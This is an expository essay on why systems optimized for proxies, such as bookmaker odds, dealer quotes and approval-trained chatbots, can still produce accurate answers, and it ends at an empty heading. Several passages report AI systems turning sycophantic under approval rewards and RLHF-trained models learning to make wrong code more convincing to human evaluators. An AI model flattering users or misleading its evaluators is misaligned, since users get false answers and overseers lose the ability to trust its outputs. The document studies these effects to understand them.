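# When a system optimized for something other than truth still gives accurate answers

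## What it means for accuracy to be a side effect

People get much of their information from systems that are optimized for something other than accuracy. A bookmaker sets odds to earn a margin, and the odds happen to contain a forecast of the match. A company may train a chatbot on whether users liked its answers, and people then ask it for facts. Accuracy here means how close the outputs come to what is true or turns out to be true. The proxy objective is the quantity that owners, traders or a training process optimize. Optimizing it sometimes reliably produces accuracy as a side effect, but the two can differ by a lot. If 90% of users like a chatbot's answers but only 60% of the answers are correct, the chatbot does much better on its proxy objective than on accuracy.

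Football odds are a case where accuracy does arise as a side effect. Decimal odds of 2.00 pay back twice the stake, which is a fair price for an outcome with a 50% chance. An analyst can convert any set of odds to implied probabilities this way after removing the bookmaker's margin. Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, did so for the top Italian league and compared the last odds before kick-off with a statistical model that rates each club's attack and defense from past goals. Over 2,660 matches, the outcome that the odds made most likely occurred 54.8% of the time, against 53.4% for the model and 40.6% for a forecast based only on how often home wins, draws and away wins occur. The odds gave better forecasts than the model in all seven seasons. Pitcan also blended the two forecasts, using earlier seasons to set the model's weight. The best weight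 was zero, both for this model and for a second one that used shots on target. Part of the gap comes from late team news, which the odds reflect and the models don't include, but that hardly counts against the odds as a source of information.

A chatbot optimized for approval can become less accurate. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later because, as OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", meaning readier to endorse whatever users thought. The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, according to the company's explanation in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, different standing instructions and repeatedly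 challenged its factual answers. It got 81.9% of the questions right when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree and validate. About 400 people also discussed policy or revised emails with these assistants. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and their ratings did not reliably distinguish the version with no special instructions from the one told to agree. These tasks were different from the factual test, so nobody in the study chose a false answer over a true one.

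### Measuring accuracy and pressure

A forecaster is calibrated if events that get probability *p* happen in a fraction *p* of cases. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a benchmark of language models' football forecasts, checks this in the usual way, by testing whether about 60% of the outcomes that a model puts at 60% occur. But calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Home teams won 44.1% of matches in Pitcan's data, so someone who announced a 44% chance of a home win before every match would be almost perfectly calibrated but would say nothing specific about any one match. By one measure, the goals model was better calibrated on home wins than the odds were. The odds were still the better forecast because they were sharper, meaning that they moved further from the average, mostly in the right direction.

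A proper scoring rule takes account of both qualities. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they really hold, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Take a forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance and pays a penalty equal to the squared gap between the report and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). Reporting 70% costs 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average. Reporting 90% costs 0.25, and so does reporting 50%. In general, someone who believes *p* and reports *q* expects to pay

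*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²,

which is smallest at *q* = *p*. Plenty of natural-looking rules fail this test. If the forecaster instead earns whatever probability the report gave to the thing that happened, an honest 70% earns 0.58 on average and a false 100% earns 0.70, so the rule pays for exaggeration.

These scores can't be calculated until someone learns whether it rained. Settlement is the later event or check that determines an output's payoff or score based on the facts. A ten-euro bet at odds of 2.00 settles at the final whistle, when it pays twenty euros or nothing, whatever the bettor thinks. People usually give a thumbs-up before anyone has checked the answer, and often nobody ever checks it.

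When many people contribute to an output, its accuracy depends on whether their mistakes cancel. Suppose 100 people guess the number of beans in a jar of 1,000, each typically off by 200 in a random direction. The average of their guesses will typically be off by about 20. Now suppose the shape of the jar also lowers every guess by 150. The average will be about 150 too low, and adding another 10,000 guessers won't fix it. The 150 is a shared error, meaning an error in the same direction across many judges, traders or training examples.

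Optimization pressure is how strongly something pushes a system toward high values of its objective. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it as the distance between a language model's behavior before and after optimization (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers). If the model writes *n* answers and a scoring program keeps the best, the distance is easy to compute. It is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, in natural logarithms, which gives 0.19 for the better of two answers, 1.4 for the best of ten, and 5.9 for the best of a thousand. The measure can compare pressure only within a single method, because reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model step by step toward higher scores, covers far more distance for the same gain than choosing the best of several answers does.

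### A judge who approves answers

Suppose a judge reads answers to factual questions and approves the ones that seem right, without looking anything up. The judge approves 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If we start with 100 of each and keep only the approved answers, 80 right answers and 40 wrong ones remain. The objective was approval, but selecting for it also raised accuracy from 50% to 67% (80 of 120).

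On a topic with a popular misconception, the judge's two approval rates swap. It approves 40% of the right answers, which sound odd, and 80% of the wrong ones, which sound like common knowledge. From 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the same procedure keeps 40 right and 80 wrong, so accuracy falls to 33%.

The selection can be repeated, with the system producing a fresh pool after each round in the same mix as the answers that survived. Each round doubles the ratio of right to wrong answers on ordinary topics and halves it on misconception topics. The last column assumes that one topic in ten carries a misconception and that every topic keeps its share of the pool.

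| Rounds | Right, ordinary topics | Right, misconception topics | Right, all topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 63% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| 4 | 94% | 6% | 85% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 90% |

Anyone who tracks only the overall figure sees steady improvement, while on a tenth of the topics the system ends up almost always wrong.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the general version for a common way of training language models, in which the model writes a group of answers, a grader scores them, and training shifts the model toward those that beat the group's average. Let *p* be the share of wrong answers and *J* the approval rate of right answers minus that of wrong ones. Then *p* changes at the rate

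d*p*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* the spread of the scores. Everything apart from *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* alone decides the direction. The judge has *J* = 0.4 on ordinary topics, and wrong answers die out; on misconception topics *J* = −0.4, and they take over. A *J* closer to zero only slows things down. Rad and colleagues corrupted the grading of a small model's Python programs by varying amounts, and accuracy did rise with training when *J* was positive and fall when it was negative. The equation also has a dead spot: if the model never produces a right answer to begin with, there is nothing for approval to amplify.

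A grader can be wrong quite often and still be useful for training, provided its mistakes are scattered. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write programs and inverted the test results for randomly chosen groups of answers. With 20% of groups inverted, the model's average score stayed within one percentage point of the score from training on clean results, though the uncertainty allows a loss of nearly three points. With 30% inverted, it stayed within about two. An inverted group pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, so with a fraction *f* inverted, the average push keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2*f* of its size. At 30% that is 0.4, the same *J* as the approving judge on ordinary topics. But Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time, and they note that random flips do not model a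 grader with lasting blind spots.

The approving judge has such blind spots. On an even mix of answers, it is wrong 30% of the time on ordinary topics and 70% of the time on the remaining tenth, for an overall error rate of 34%. If the errors were spread evenly across topics, *J* would be 0.32 everywhere and repeated selection would approach full accuracy. Accuracy instead stays at 90% because the judge is wrong more often than right on a tenth of the topics.

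Adding judges makes the contrast starker. If 101 judges with the same approval rates vote independently on each answer, and only answers approved by a majority are kept, one round starting from an even mix yields about 98% right answers on ordinary topics and about 2% on misconception topics. Majority voting averages out each judge's individual noise and leaves the tendencies they share.

The arithmetic assumes that the approval rates stay fixed, but training may change them. In the programming experiment of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training on human approval barely improved correctness, but wrong answers became more convincing, and the rate at which human evaluators misjudged the programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. For the approving judge, a similar change would raise the 40% during training and reduce *J*.

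### Goodhart's law, and why accurate proxies are a puzzle

People usually expect that optimizing hard for a proxy will weaken its connection to the target. The British economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, lists four mechanisms. In the regressional one, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will rarely get the best players. In the extremal one, hard selection leads to cases so unusual that the old correlation no longer holds. In the causal one, someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal, and in the adversarial one, other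 people game the measure.

Gao and colleagues observed this in an experiment where one large network that scores answers stood in for the truth and smaller networks learned to imitate it. As they selected answers more strongly by a small network's score, the large network's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-*n* selection, the large network's score followed *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* is the square root of the distance defined above and *α* and *β* depend on the small network. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value at *d* = *α*/*β*. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a strong conclusion about general-purpose AI: no written objective fully captures what developers want, active harm to the real goal is a plausible default under continued optimization, and nobody can tell in advance where that harm would begin.

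In *Odds-setters as forecasters*, Forrest, Goddard and Simmons (2005) studied nearly 10,000 English football matches and found that bookmakers' odds became better forecasts over five years. Growing competition had probably made imprecise odds more expensive for bookmakers during that period. Accuracy improved while the pressure on bookmakers to protect their profits seems to have increased, but this coincidence is only weak evidence that one caused the other.

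Goodhart's law holds only under certain conditions, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) work out some of them in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They treat the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy, and model optimization pressure by looking only at cases where the proxy exceeds a threshold *m*, then raising *m*. If the goal and discrepancy are independent and bell-shaped with variances 4 and 1, the expected goal grows as about 0.8*m*. They call this case benign because the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the proxy among the selected cases falls toward zero. They also construct a case where extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme values of the goal, and a large discrepancy tends to accompany a low goal. In that case, raising *m* drives the goal to its minimum.

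Maier and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody can tell which regime applies when nobody can write the goal down. That is a serious objection for human preferences in general. Accuracy is easier to write down, at least where outcomes are settled. Pitcan, for example, could score the odds against the results. For a given system, the question is therefore what keeps its discrepancy small, and whether that still works when the pressure rises or outcomes are no longer settled.

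### Four questions

Whether optimizing for a proxy also produces accuracy depends on the answers to four questions, which the example of the approving judge helps explain.

1. *Where does truth enter the objective?* Some step has to make the score higher when the output is right. For the judge it is the 40-point gap between the two approval rates, and the gap comes from whatever the judge already knows. With no gap, selection does nothing for accuracy, however long it runs.

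2. *Are the errors shared?* An error rate of 34% was compatible with near-perfect accuracy and also with a tenth of all topics going almost entirely wrong. The rate alone is not enough to go on. One also has to know whether the mistakes line up, between people and from one occasion to the next.

3. *How hard does anything push on the objective?* A single round of approval costs the misconception topics 17 points and ten rounds cost them nearly everything. Pressure can also change the judge, as it did the human evaluators of programs.

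4. *What happens on questions nobody can check?* Measurements of accuracy come from questions with a settlement, and people often want help with the other kind. A system may carry over to those whatever made it accurate on the checkable ones. Or it may have picked up some other habit, such as giving the answer the judge expects, that happened to coincide with accuracy wherever anyone looked. Its record on checkable questions could be the same in both cases.

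## A bookmaker who balances the book

According to a popular account, a bookmaker needs no opinion about who will win. If it sets odds that attract the right amount of money to each side, it earns the same profit whatever the result. Economists have described bookmakers this way since at least 1967, as Whelan (2026) shows in *The Book Balancing Myth*, a set of lecture slides. If the account is right, the forecast in the odds comes entirely from the bettors, and a bookmaker that knows nothing about a match still publishes a probability for it.

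### The balance condition

In Whelan's example, bettors have staked €800 on the favorite in a tennis match and €200 on the opponent. The bookmaker wants to pay out €950 whoever wins and keep €50. The odds must therefore be 950/800 = 1.1875 on the favorite and 950/200 = 4.75 on the opponent. Dividing 1 by each of these odds gives 84.2% and 21.1%, which add up to 105.3%. The excess over 100%, called the overround, is the bookmaker's margin as it appears in the odds. Dividing both percentages by 1.053 removes the overround and leaves implied probabilities of 80% and 20%, the same as the two players' shares of the money staked.

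That match is no accident. Let *q* be the favorite's implied probability and *m* the fraction of all stakes that the bookmaker means to keep, so that the odds are (1 − *m*)/*q* on the favorite and (1 − *m*)/(1 − *q*) on the opponent. If a share *s* of the money is on the favorite, then for each euro staked in total the bookmaker pays out

*s*(1 − *m*)/*q* if the favorite wins, and (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*)/(1 − *q*) if the opponent wins.

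The two are equal only when *s* = *q*, so in a balanced book each side's share of the money equals its implied probability. Both sides have equal money only if the odds are equal.

A pari-mutuel pool, the system at many racetracks, meets this condition automatically. The operator collects all the stakes, deducts a fraction *m*, and divides the rest among the winners in proportion to their stakes. Each winning euro therefore returns (1 − *m*)/*s*, and the implied probability equals the share of the money, but bettors learn their odds only after betting closes. A bookmaker fixes the odds on each bet when it accepts the bet, so it can only approach balance, by shortening the odds on a side that attracts too much money and lengthening them on the other.

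### An example with a 60% favorite

Suppose the favorite's true chance of winning is 60% and the bookmaker charges no margin. Bettors' estimates of that chance are spread evenly from 50% to 70%. Each bettor stakes one dollar on the side they think is underpriced, so someone who estimates 63% backs the favorite if the odds imply a chance below 63% and the underdog if they imply a chance above it.

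At an accurate price of 60%, half of the bettors think the favorite is underpriced and half think the underdog is. With 100 bettors, $50 goes on each side. The odds are 1.67 and 2.50, so the bookmaker pays out $83 if the favorite wins and $125 if the underdog does. It breaks even on average, but its book is not balanced. To balance it, the bookmaker offers better odds on the favorite and worse odds on the underdog until the share of bettors above the price equals the price. The share with estimates above *q* is (0.70 − *q*)/0.20, so the condition is

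(0.70 − *q*)/0.20 = *q*, which gives *q* = 0.70/1.20 = 58.3%.

Now $58.30 backs the favorite at odds of 1.714 and $41.70 backs the underdog at 2.40, and the bookmaker pays out $100 either way.

The underdog wins 40% of the time and its price implies 41.7%, so the price is within two points of the truth even though the bookmaker never had to estimate anything. The small error is in the direction predicted by the favorite-longshot bias, in which odds overstate the chances of unlikely outcomes and understate those of likely ones. It arises here because equal numbers of bettors back each side at the true price, but balancing the book requires more money on the favorite.

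The accuracy came from the assumption that bettors are right on average. If their estimates ran from 40% to 60% instead, the same calculation would give 0.60/1.20 = 50%, no matter how many bettors there were.

Some bettors also don't respond to the price at all. Let a fraction *φ* of the money come from fans who always back the favorite, while everyone else bets as before. The balance condition becomes

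*φ* + (1 − *φ*)(0.70 − *q*)/0.20 = *q*.

With 30% fans this is 0.30 + 0.70 × (3.5 − 5*q*) = *q*, or 2.75 = 4.5*q*, and the price is 61.1%. With 60% fans it is 0.60 + 0.40 × (3.5 − 5*q*) = *q*, or 2 = 3*q*, and the price is 66.7%. With 80% fans the price is 80%. The formula would give 75%, but it doesn't apply above 70%, because nobody apart from the fans puts the favorite's chance that high. All the other money is then on the underdog, and the second term is zero. Whenever the fans' share of the money is above 70%, the price measures only that share.

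| Money from fans | Other bettors who back the favorite | Balanced price of the favorite | Average return on an underdog bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.3% | 58.3% | −4% |
| 20% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| 30% | 44.4% | 61.1% | +3% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 66.7% | +20% |
| 80% | 0% | 80.0% | +100% |

With 20% fans the price is exactly right, but only because their loyalty happens to cancel the pull toward 50%.

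The last column shows what could correct the price. Bets settle on the result of the match, so someone who knows the true chance can double their money on average by betting against a crowd that is 80% fans. But to correct the price, informed bettors would have to put $50 on the underdog for every $100 from the existing bettors. At a price of 60%, there would then be $90 on the favorite ($80 from fans and $10 from others) and $60 on the underdog, which is a balanced book.

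### Evidence from bookmakers' books

To check whether bookmakers do any of this, researchers need to see the bets as well as the odds. Levitt (2002), in *How Do Markets Function?*, used data from a contest that an online sportsbook ran during the 2001–02 season of the NFL, the top American football league. The 285 entrants paid $250 each and picked five games a week against the point spread, a handicap on the favorite. A bet on a team favored by three points wins only if the team wins by more than three. The handicap gives each side about an even chance, and bets on both sides pay the same odds, so in this market a balanced book means equal money on both sides.

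The entrants made 19,770 picks on 242 games. If they had picked by tossing coins, the more popular side would have drawn no more than 55% of the picks in nearly two thirds of games. That happened in only a fifth. In the median game, almost two thirds of the picks were on one side. Favorites drew 60.6% of picks overall and 68.2% when playing away from home. A bookmaker knows which team is favored and which is at home, so one that wanted to balance the picks could have adjusted the spread.

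Levitt's explanation is that an unbalanced book earns more. Let *f* be the share of money on the favorite, *p* the chance that the favorite beats the spread, and *v* the bookmaker's commission, normally 10% on losing bets. Levitt's formula for the expected profit per unit staked can be rearranged as

*v*/2 + 2(2 + *v*)(*f* − ½)(½ − *p*).

The second term is zero if the money is evenly split or the spread is accurate, so the bookmaker earns the same 5% on average in either case. If bettors would favor one side at an accurate spread, the bookmaker can earn more by making that side slightly worse value, as long as it still attracts most of the money. If bettors leave the popular side at a steady rate as its value worsens, the most profitable spread is exactly halfway between the accurate one and the one that balances the book.

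The game results fit this. Over 21 seasons and almost 5,000 games, favorites playing away beat the spread only 46.7% of the time. Someone who always bet against them would have made a little under two cents per dollar staked, so the bookmakers had distorted the spreads about as far as they could without giving bettors easy profits. Levitt estimates that the distortion raised their gross profit from 5.0% to 6.16% of a standard stake. It also made the spreads about three percentage points less accurate for these games. Balancing the book would have made them even less accurate, because the bookmakers would have had to move the spreads further against the popular side.

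The weak point is that contest picks are not bets with the bookmaker. The entrants couldn't stake more on the games they felt surest about, and Levitt concedes that rich bettors outside the contest might have taken the unpopular side. *Bettor Biases and the 'Home-Underdog' Bias in the NFL*, by Humphreys, Paul and Weinbach, reached a similar conclusion from detailed betting data. It found that bettors predictably favored the best teams and that sportsbooks did not seem to balance the money.

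*Illegal Sports Bookmakers* (Strumpf, 2003) examines records that the authorities seized from six illegal bookmakers in and around New York City between 1995 and 2000. The largest took nearly $200 million a year in bets and never shed risk by placing bets of its own with another bookmaker. Strumpf calculates that the bets it accepted on one representative day could have left it anywhere from $210,000 down to $250,000 up. When it stood to lose $25,000 on a team, it raised that team's price by only 0.4 percentage points. One of the smallest bookmakers shed some risk roughly every other day, but not every time its book was lopsided. Strumpf acknowledges that people who run illegal businesses and get arrested may well be unusually fond of risk.

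The illegal bookmakers mostly copied their prices from the legal ones in Las Vegas. For one small operation, the Las Vegas line accounted for 99.9% of the variation in its own line. The main exceptions involved fans. Small bookmakers shifted the spread by about a point against New York teams, and the largest charged individual customers more if they always backed the same team. Strumpf estimates that loyal supporters of the New York Yankees, a baseball team, would pay an extra 4.2 cents per dollar staked. A bookmaker that can charge fans separately has no reason to let them move everyone else's price, as they do in the worked example.

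Some of this information is now public. DraftKings, one of the largest American sportsbooks, publishes the share of money bet on each side of its markets, and Whelan's *The Balanced Book Myth* found that these shares almost never match the odds. Late in the 2026 season, five favorites in one week of NFL games each drew at least 75% of the money bet against the spread, according to Covers' *NFL Bettors Load Up on Favorites for Week 12's Sunday Slate* (2026). Covers' *NFL Bettors Pile Onto 9 Road Favorites in Week 13* (2026) suggests that bettors still have the preference for visiting favorites that Levitt found.

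Those figures alone don't rule out that DraftKings offsets its risk somewhere else, but its financial results make that unlikely, because a balanced book would earn its margin whichever team won. In the third quarter of 2025, a handful of NFL results cut the share of stakes that DraftKings kept to 5.2%, against a target of 11% for the year, according to Legal Sports Report's *DraftKings Shrugs Off $300M NFL Hit With ESPN, Prediction Deals*. The quarter before, favorable results had added about $100 million in revenue. DraftKings (2025) told investors that such swings typically even out over a season. Other sportsbooks take the same kind of risk. When favorites won 14 of 15 NFL games in one week of 2026, it cost sportsbooks money, as Purdum (2026) reported in *NFL betting favorites win 14 of 15 games*.

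Records from a German bookmaker resemble the example with 80% fans. Its customers could bet on whether a soccer match would have more or fewer than 2.5 goals, and about 80% of the money was on more, presumably because people don't enjoy hoping that nobody scores. To balance its book, the bookmaker would have had to set odds that implied a probability near 80% for a high-scoring match. But Flepp, Nüesch and Franck, whose 2016 study Whelan summarizes, found no such adjustment, and bets on the two sides earned the same average return. The lopsided demand hadn't distorted the odds, because the bookmaker was willing to lose money when a match had three or more goals.

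### Firms that take positions and firms that follow the money

Position-taking bookmakers estimate the probability, add a margin, and accept that they will lose on some matches. They argue that the results of different games are largely independent, so gains and losses average out over hundreds of games, and a firm has little need to give up profit to avoid individual losses. Levitt calculated that a bookmaker with 63% of the money on one side of every game would have a losing NFL season less than once in a hundred years. Jay Kornegay, who long ran one of the best-known sportsbooks in Las Vegas, called the idea that bookmakers want to balance every game "a little urban legend", though he added that in a perfect world they would.

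The case for balancing is stronger for firms that have thin margins and accept large bets from anyone, including people who may know more than they do. Such a firm earns its money from volume, and if it adjusts its odds as bets arrive, it doesn't need to forecast better than its customers and has little reason to turn away winners. *New Entry and Strategic Group Emergence in the soccer betting market* compares a firm of this type, the Asian online bookmaker SBOBet, with Ladbrokes, a British chain that took positions and reserved the right to refuse bets. It uses both firms' odds on 2,132 matches in six European leagues in 2012–13, recorded at eight times from a day before kick-off to the last second.

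SBOBet changed its odds between those moments an average of 5.4 times per match, and Ladbrokes 0.8 times. When Ladbrokes did change its odds, it typically closed about half of the gap to SBOBet's earlier odds. SBOBet's odds a day ahead helped predict Ladbrokes' final odds, but Ladbrokes' odds a day ahead didn't help predict SBOBet's. SBOBet's final odds also forecast the results better. They scored 0.112 and Ladbrokes' scored 0.109, up from 0.109 and 0.107 a day earlier, on a measure of fit where zero means no better than giving a home win, a draw and an away win a one-third chance each.

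The study concludes that skilled bettors moved SBOBet's odds and that Ladbrokes, which tried to keep such bettors out, got their information secondhand. It presents this as evidence against Levitt, who argued that bookmakers forecast better than their customers. In Levitt's contest, the spread of entrants' results looked like the result of coin tossing, and earlier success didn't predict later success. The two findings are easier to reconcile than the study suggests, because Levitt's 285 entrants could have had no special skill even if a few professionals betting large stakes on European soccer a decade later did.

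The difference in forecasting is small, however, and the study includes only one bookmaker of each type. A bigger problem is that it has no data on how much money was bet. It classes SBOBet as a balancer because the firm published its maximum stakes and seemed indifferent to who was betting. We would expect frequent changes in odds from a firm that balances its book, but also from one that revises its own estimate when a skilled customer bets. According to the study itself, a bookmaker should be expected to cut its odds further after a large bet by someone it knows to be skilled, whereas a pure balancer would respond the same way to an equal bet from anyone.

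So much of the accuracy credited to balanced demand probably has other sources. Position-taking bookmakers make their own estimates, and a wrong one costs them money at settlement. Skilled bettors have the same incentive. They move the odds at firms that accept their bets, and also at firms that don't, because those firms copy the odds. Most other bets are a poor guide to the result, because bettors share a preference for favorites, visiting teams and goals. The odds that beat Pitcan's statistical models were final odds, which skilled bettors had had the most time to influence.

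### Why longshots are overpriced

The favorite-longshot bias in the worked example was small, but researchers have found the same pattern in real odds since 1949, first at racetracks and later in many markets with fixed odds. *Risk Aversion and Favorite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market* (Whelan, 2022) shows it in 56,004 professional tennis matches. The less likely a player was to win, the larger the share of their stakes bettors lost. If the odds had differed from the true probabilities only by an even margin, that share would have been the same for every kind of player. Levitt's finding that favorites attracted too much money doesn't contradict this pattern, because the point spread gives both teams about an even chance, so neither side of the bet is a longshot.

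Most explanations start with the bettors. They may disagree, as in the example, which follows a 1977 model by the economist Mukhtar Ali. Some may accept poor value because they enjoy a small chance of a large win. People may also overestimate small probabilities, as Kahneman and Tversky proposed in prospect theory. And if some bettors choose at random, they put as much money on the outsider as on the favorite. Any of these would push money toward longshots and shorten their odds, because the amounts bet set the odds in a pari-mutuel pool.

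Whelan argues that none of them should matter much when bookmakers compete on fixed odds. Suppose a fair price for an outsider, after costs, is 4.75. A bookmaker might find plenty of people willing to take 4.00, but a rival could offer 4.50, win their business and still make a good profit. Competition would continue until the odds reached 4.75, even if bettors were very fond of outsiders. This depends on bettors comparing prices, which some evidently don't or can't do, like the Yankees supporters who kept paying extra.

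Whelan's own explanation combines disagreement among bettors with bookmakers who dislike risk. Suppose a favorite has an 80% chance of winning, bettors' estimates of that chance are spread evenly from 70% to 90%, and the bookmaker's margin is 5%. The odds are 0.95/0.8 = 1.19 on the favorite and 0.95/0.2 = 4.75 on the outsider. Only people who put the favorite's chance above 84.2% will back it, and only people who put it below 78.9% will back the outsider. The margin discourages more of the favorite's backers, so out of every 100 potential bettors, 29 choose the favorite and 44 choose the outsider. If each stakes a dollar, the bookmaker takes in $73. It makes about $39 if the favorite wins and loses about $136 if the outsider does. On average it still earns its 5%, but a bookmaker worried about the $136 loss will shorten the odds on the outsider and can lengthen those on the favorite, which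 produces the favorite-longshot bias. A bookmaker that cared only about risk would end up with pari-mutuel odds.

This explanation needs bookmakers to be more risk averse than they seem to be. The evidence that they don't balance their books is also evidence that they tolerate risk well. Strumpf's largest bookmaker seemed indifferent to risk, and the smaller ones were only slightly averse to it. If avoiding risk produced the bias, then of SBOBet and Ladbrokes, the firm that supposedly balanced its book should show more of it, but both firms' final odds needed almost the same slight correction away from longshots. The bias also appears without any bookmaker. On Betfair, an exchange where bettors trade with one another, Whelan found that bets on longshots lost heavily in the later stages of matches. Economists have also looked for the bias on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket.

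Another explanation, which the economist Hyun Song Shin developed in the early 1990s, requires neither risk aversion nor mistaken bettors. Some customers may have inside information, and the bookmaker can't tell who they are. An insider who backs a winner at odds of 20 costs the bookmaker nineteen times the stake, compared with a fifth of the stake at odds of 1.20. The bookmaker therefore protects itself most by shortening the longest odds. Whelan doubts that many people have useful inside information about heavily reported matches. The explanation is more plausible for horse racing, where stable staff may know how fit a horse is. Dealers in financial markets face a similar problem whenever a stranger wants to trade.

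## A dealer who only tries not to lose to better-informed traders

A dealer quotes two prices, a bid at which it will buy and a higher ask at which it will sell, and anyone can accept either. Informed traders, who know something about the outcome that the price does not yet reflect, buy only when the ask is too low and sell only when the bid is too high, so the dealer loses money to them on average. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) shows which quotes let a dealer break even despite these losses. Those quotes become more accurate as people trade, even if the dealer learns only whether each customer bought or sold.

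### Quotes that allow for what a trade reveals

In the model, traders arrive one at a time, look at the two quotes, and buy one unit, sell one unit or leave. Some are informed, and the rest are liquidity traders, who trade for unrelated reasons such as needing cash. The dealer has no costs and doesn't mind risk, and competition from equally knowledgeable dealers reduces its expected profit on every trade to zero.

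Take a contract that pays $1 if some event happens, and suppose the dealer starts with a 50% chance. Of the traders, 20% are informed and know the answer. The other 80% buy or sell with equal probability, whatever the price. If the dealer sold at 50 cents, it would lose 50 cents to every informed buyer and earn nothing from the others. It has to charge what the contract is worth *given that somebody has just bought it*. If the event is going to happen, the next trader buys with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If it isn't, only liquidity traders buy, and the probability is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of the event after a purchase is

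(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.60.

So the ask is 60 cents, and the same calculation for a sale gives a bid of 40 cents. Out of 100 traders, the dealer expects 10 informed purchases that cost it 40 cents each and 40 liquidity purchases that earn it 10 cents each, so the losses and gains cancel.

After a trader buys at 60 cents, the dealer puts the event's probability at 60%, so it has no reason to regret the price. It then repeats the calculation from 60% and quotes 50 and 69 cents. If the next trader also buys, the dealer's estimate rises to 69%. Each purchase multiplies the odds of the event by (1 + *α*)/(1 − *α*), where *α* is the informed share of traders, and each sale divides them by the same factor. Here the factor is 1.5, so two purchases take the odds from 1 to 2.25.

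### Why the price approaches the truth

If the event is going to happen, 60% of traders buy, and purchases outnumber sales by about 20 in every 100 trades. The price reaches 99% once the dealer has seen 12 more purchases than sales, which takes 60 trades on average. If only 10% of traders are informed, the dealer needs to see 23 more purchases than sales, which takes about 230 trades. Halving the informed share roughly quadruples the number of trades needed because each trade moves the price about half as far and the surplus of purchases builds up half as fast.

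Glosten and Milgrom's general argument doesn't depend on these numbers. Every trade takes place at the dealer's best current estimate, so nobody who knows only what the dealer knows can predict whether the next trade's price will be higher or lower. The variances of unpredictable changes add up, and their total can't exceed the variance of the contract's final value, which is 0.25 for an even chance of $1 or nothing. A wide gap between bid and ask makes these changes large, so the gap can't stay wide through an unlimited number of trades. It closes only when the dealer can learn nothing more from a trade, which means informed traders agree with the price. The proof requires that purchases and sales both stay reasonably likely.

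The price converges on what the informed traders believe, so it will be wrong if they all believe the same false report. Das's *A Learning Market-Maker in the Glosten-Milgrom Model* relaxes the assumption that these traders have perfect knowledge. It gives the dealer a method for tracking a changing value from the trades of people who know it only approximately.

The dealer's accuracy also depends on its assumptions about its customers. If it assumes 20% are informed and the true figure is 10%, it overreacts to each trade, but the price still moves in the right direction. Misjudging the liquidity traders is more dangerous. Suppose 70% of them buy and 30% sell, while the dealer assumes an even split. If 20% of traders are informed and the event is not going to happen, 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of trades are still purchases, so the price climbs toward 100%. A dealer who knew about this imbalance would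 treat purchases as weaker evidence and sales as stronger evidence. It would open with quotes of 35 and 58 cents, and its price would still converge to the truth.

### Dealers who manage their stock

Earlier models explained a dealer's price changes by its inventory. A dealer that has sold many contracts stands to lose a lot if the event happens, so it raises both its buying and selling prices to discourage buyers and attract sellers, then lowers them once its inventory is back to normal. Like a bookmaker balancing the book, it doesn't need to consider why people are buying.

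If the liquidity traders were evenly split, as in the first example, this dealer's price would also approach the truth. Informed traders would keep buying at any price below $1, which would shrink the dealer's stock and force it to keep raising its quotes. But this dealer adjusts its quotes until purchases equal sales, regardless of why people are trading. If 70% of liquidity traders buy out of habit, it raises the price toward $1 even for an event that won't happen, and it has no reason to look for the mistake.

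Researchers can tell the two kinds of dealer apart by checking whether price changes reverse. An inventory adjustment reverses when the stock recovers, while a change based on what a trade revealed has no tendency to reverse. The usual measure of a trade's effect on the price is Kyle's lambda, from a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. It is how much the price moves per unit of net purchases, and a high value suggests that many traders are informed. In the worked example, one net purchase raises the logarithm of the odds by 0.41 if 20% of traders are informed and by 0.20 if 10% are.

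### A forecaster without a prior

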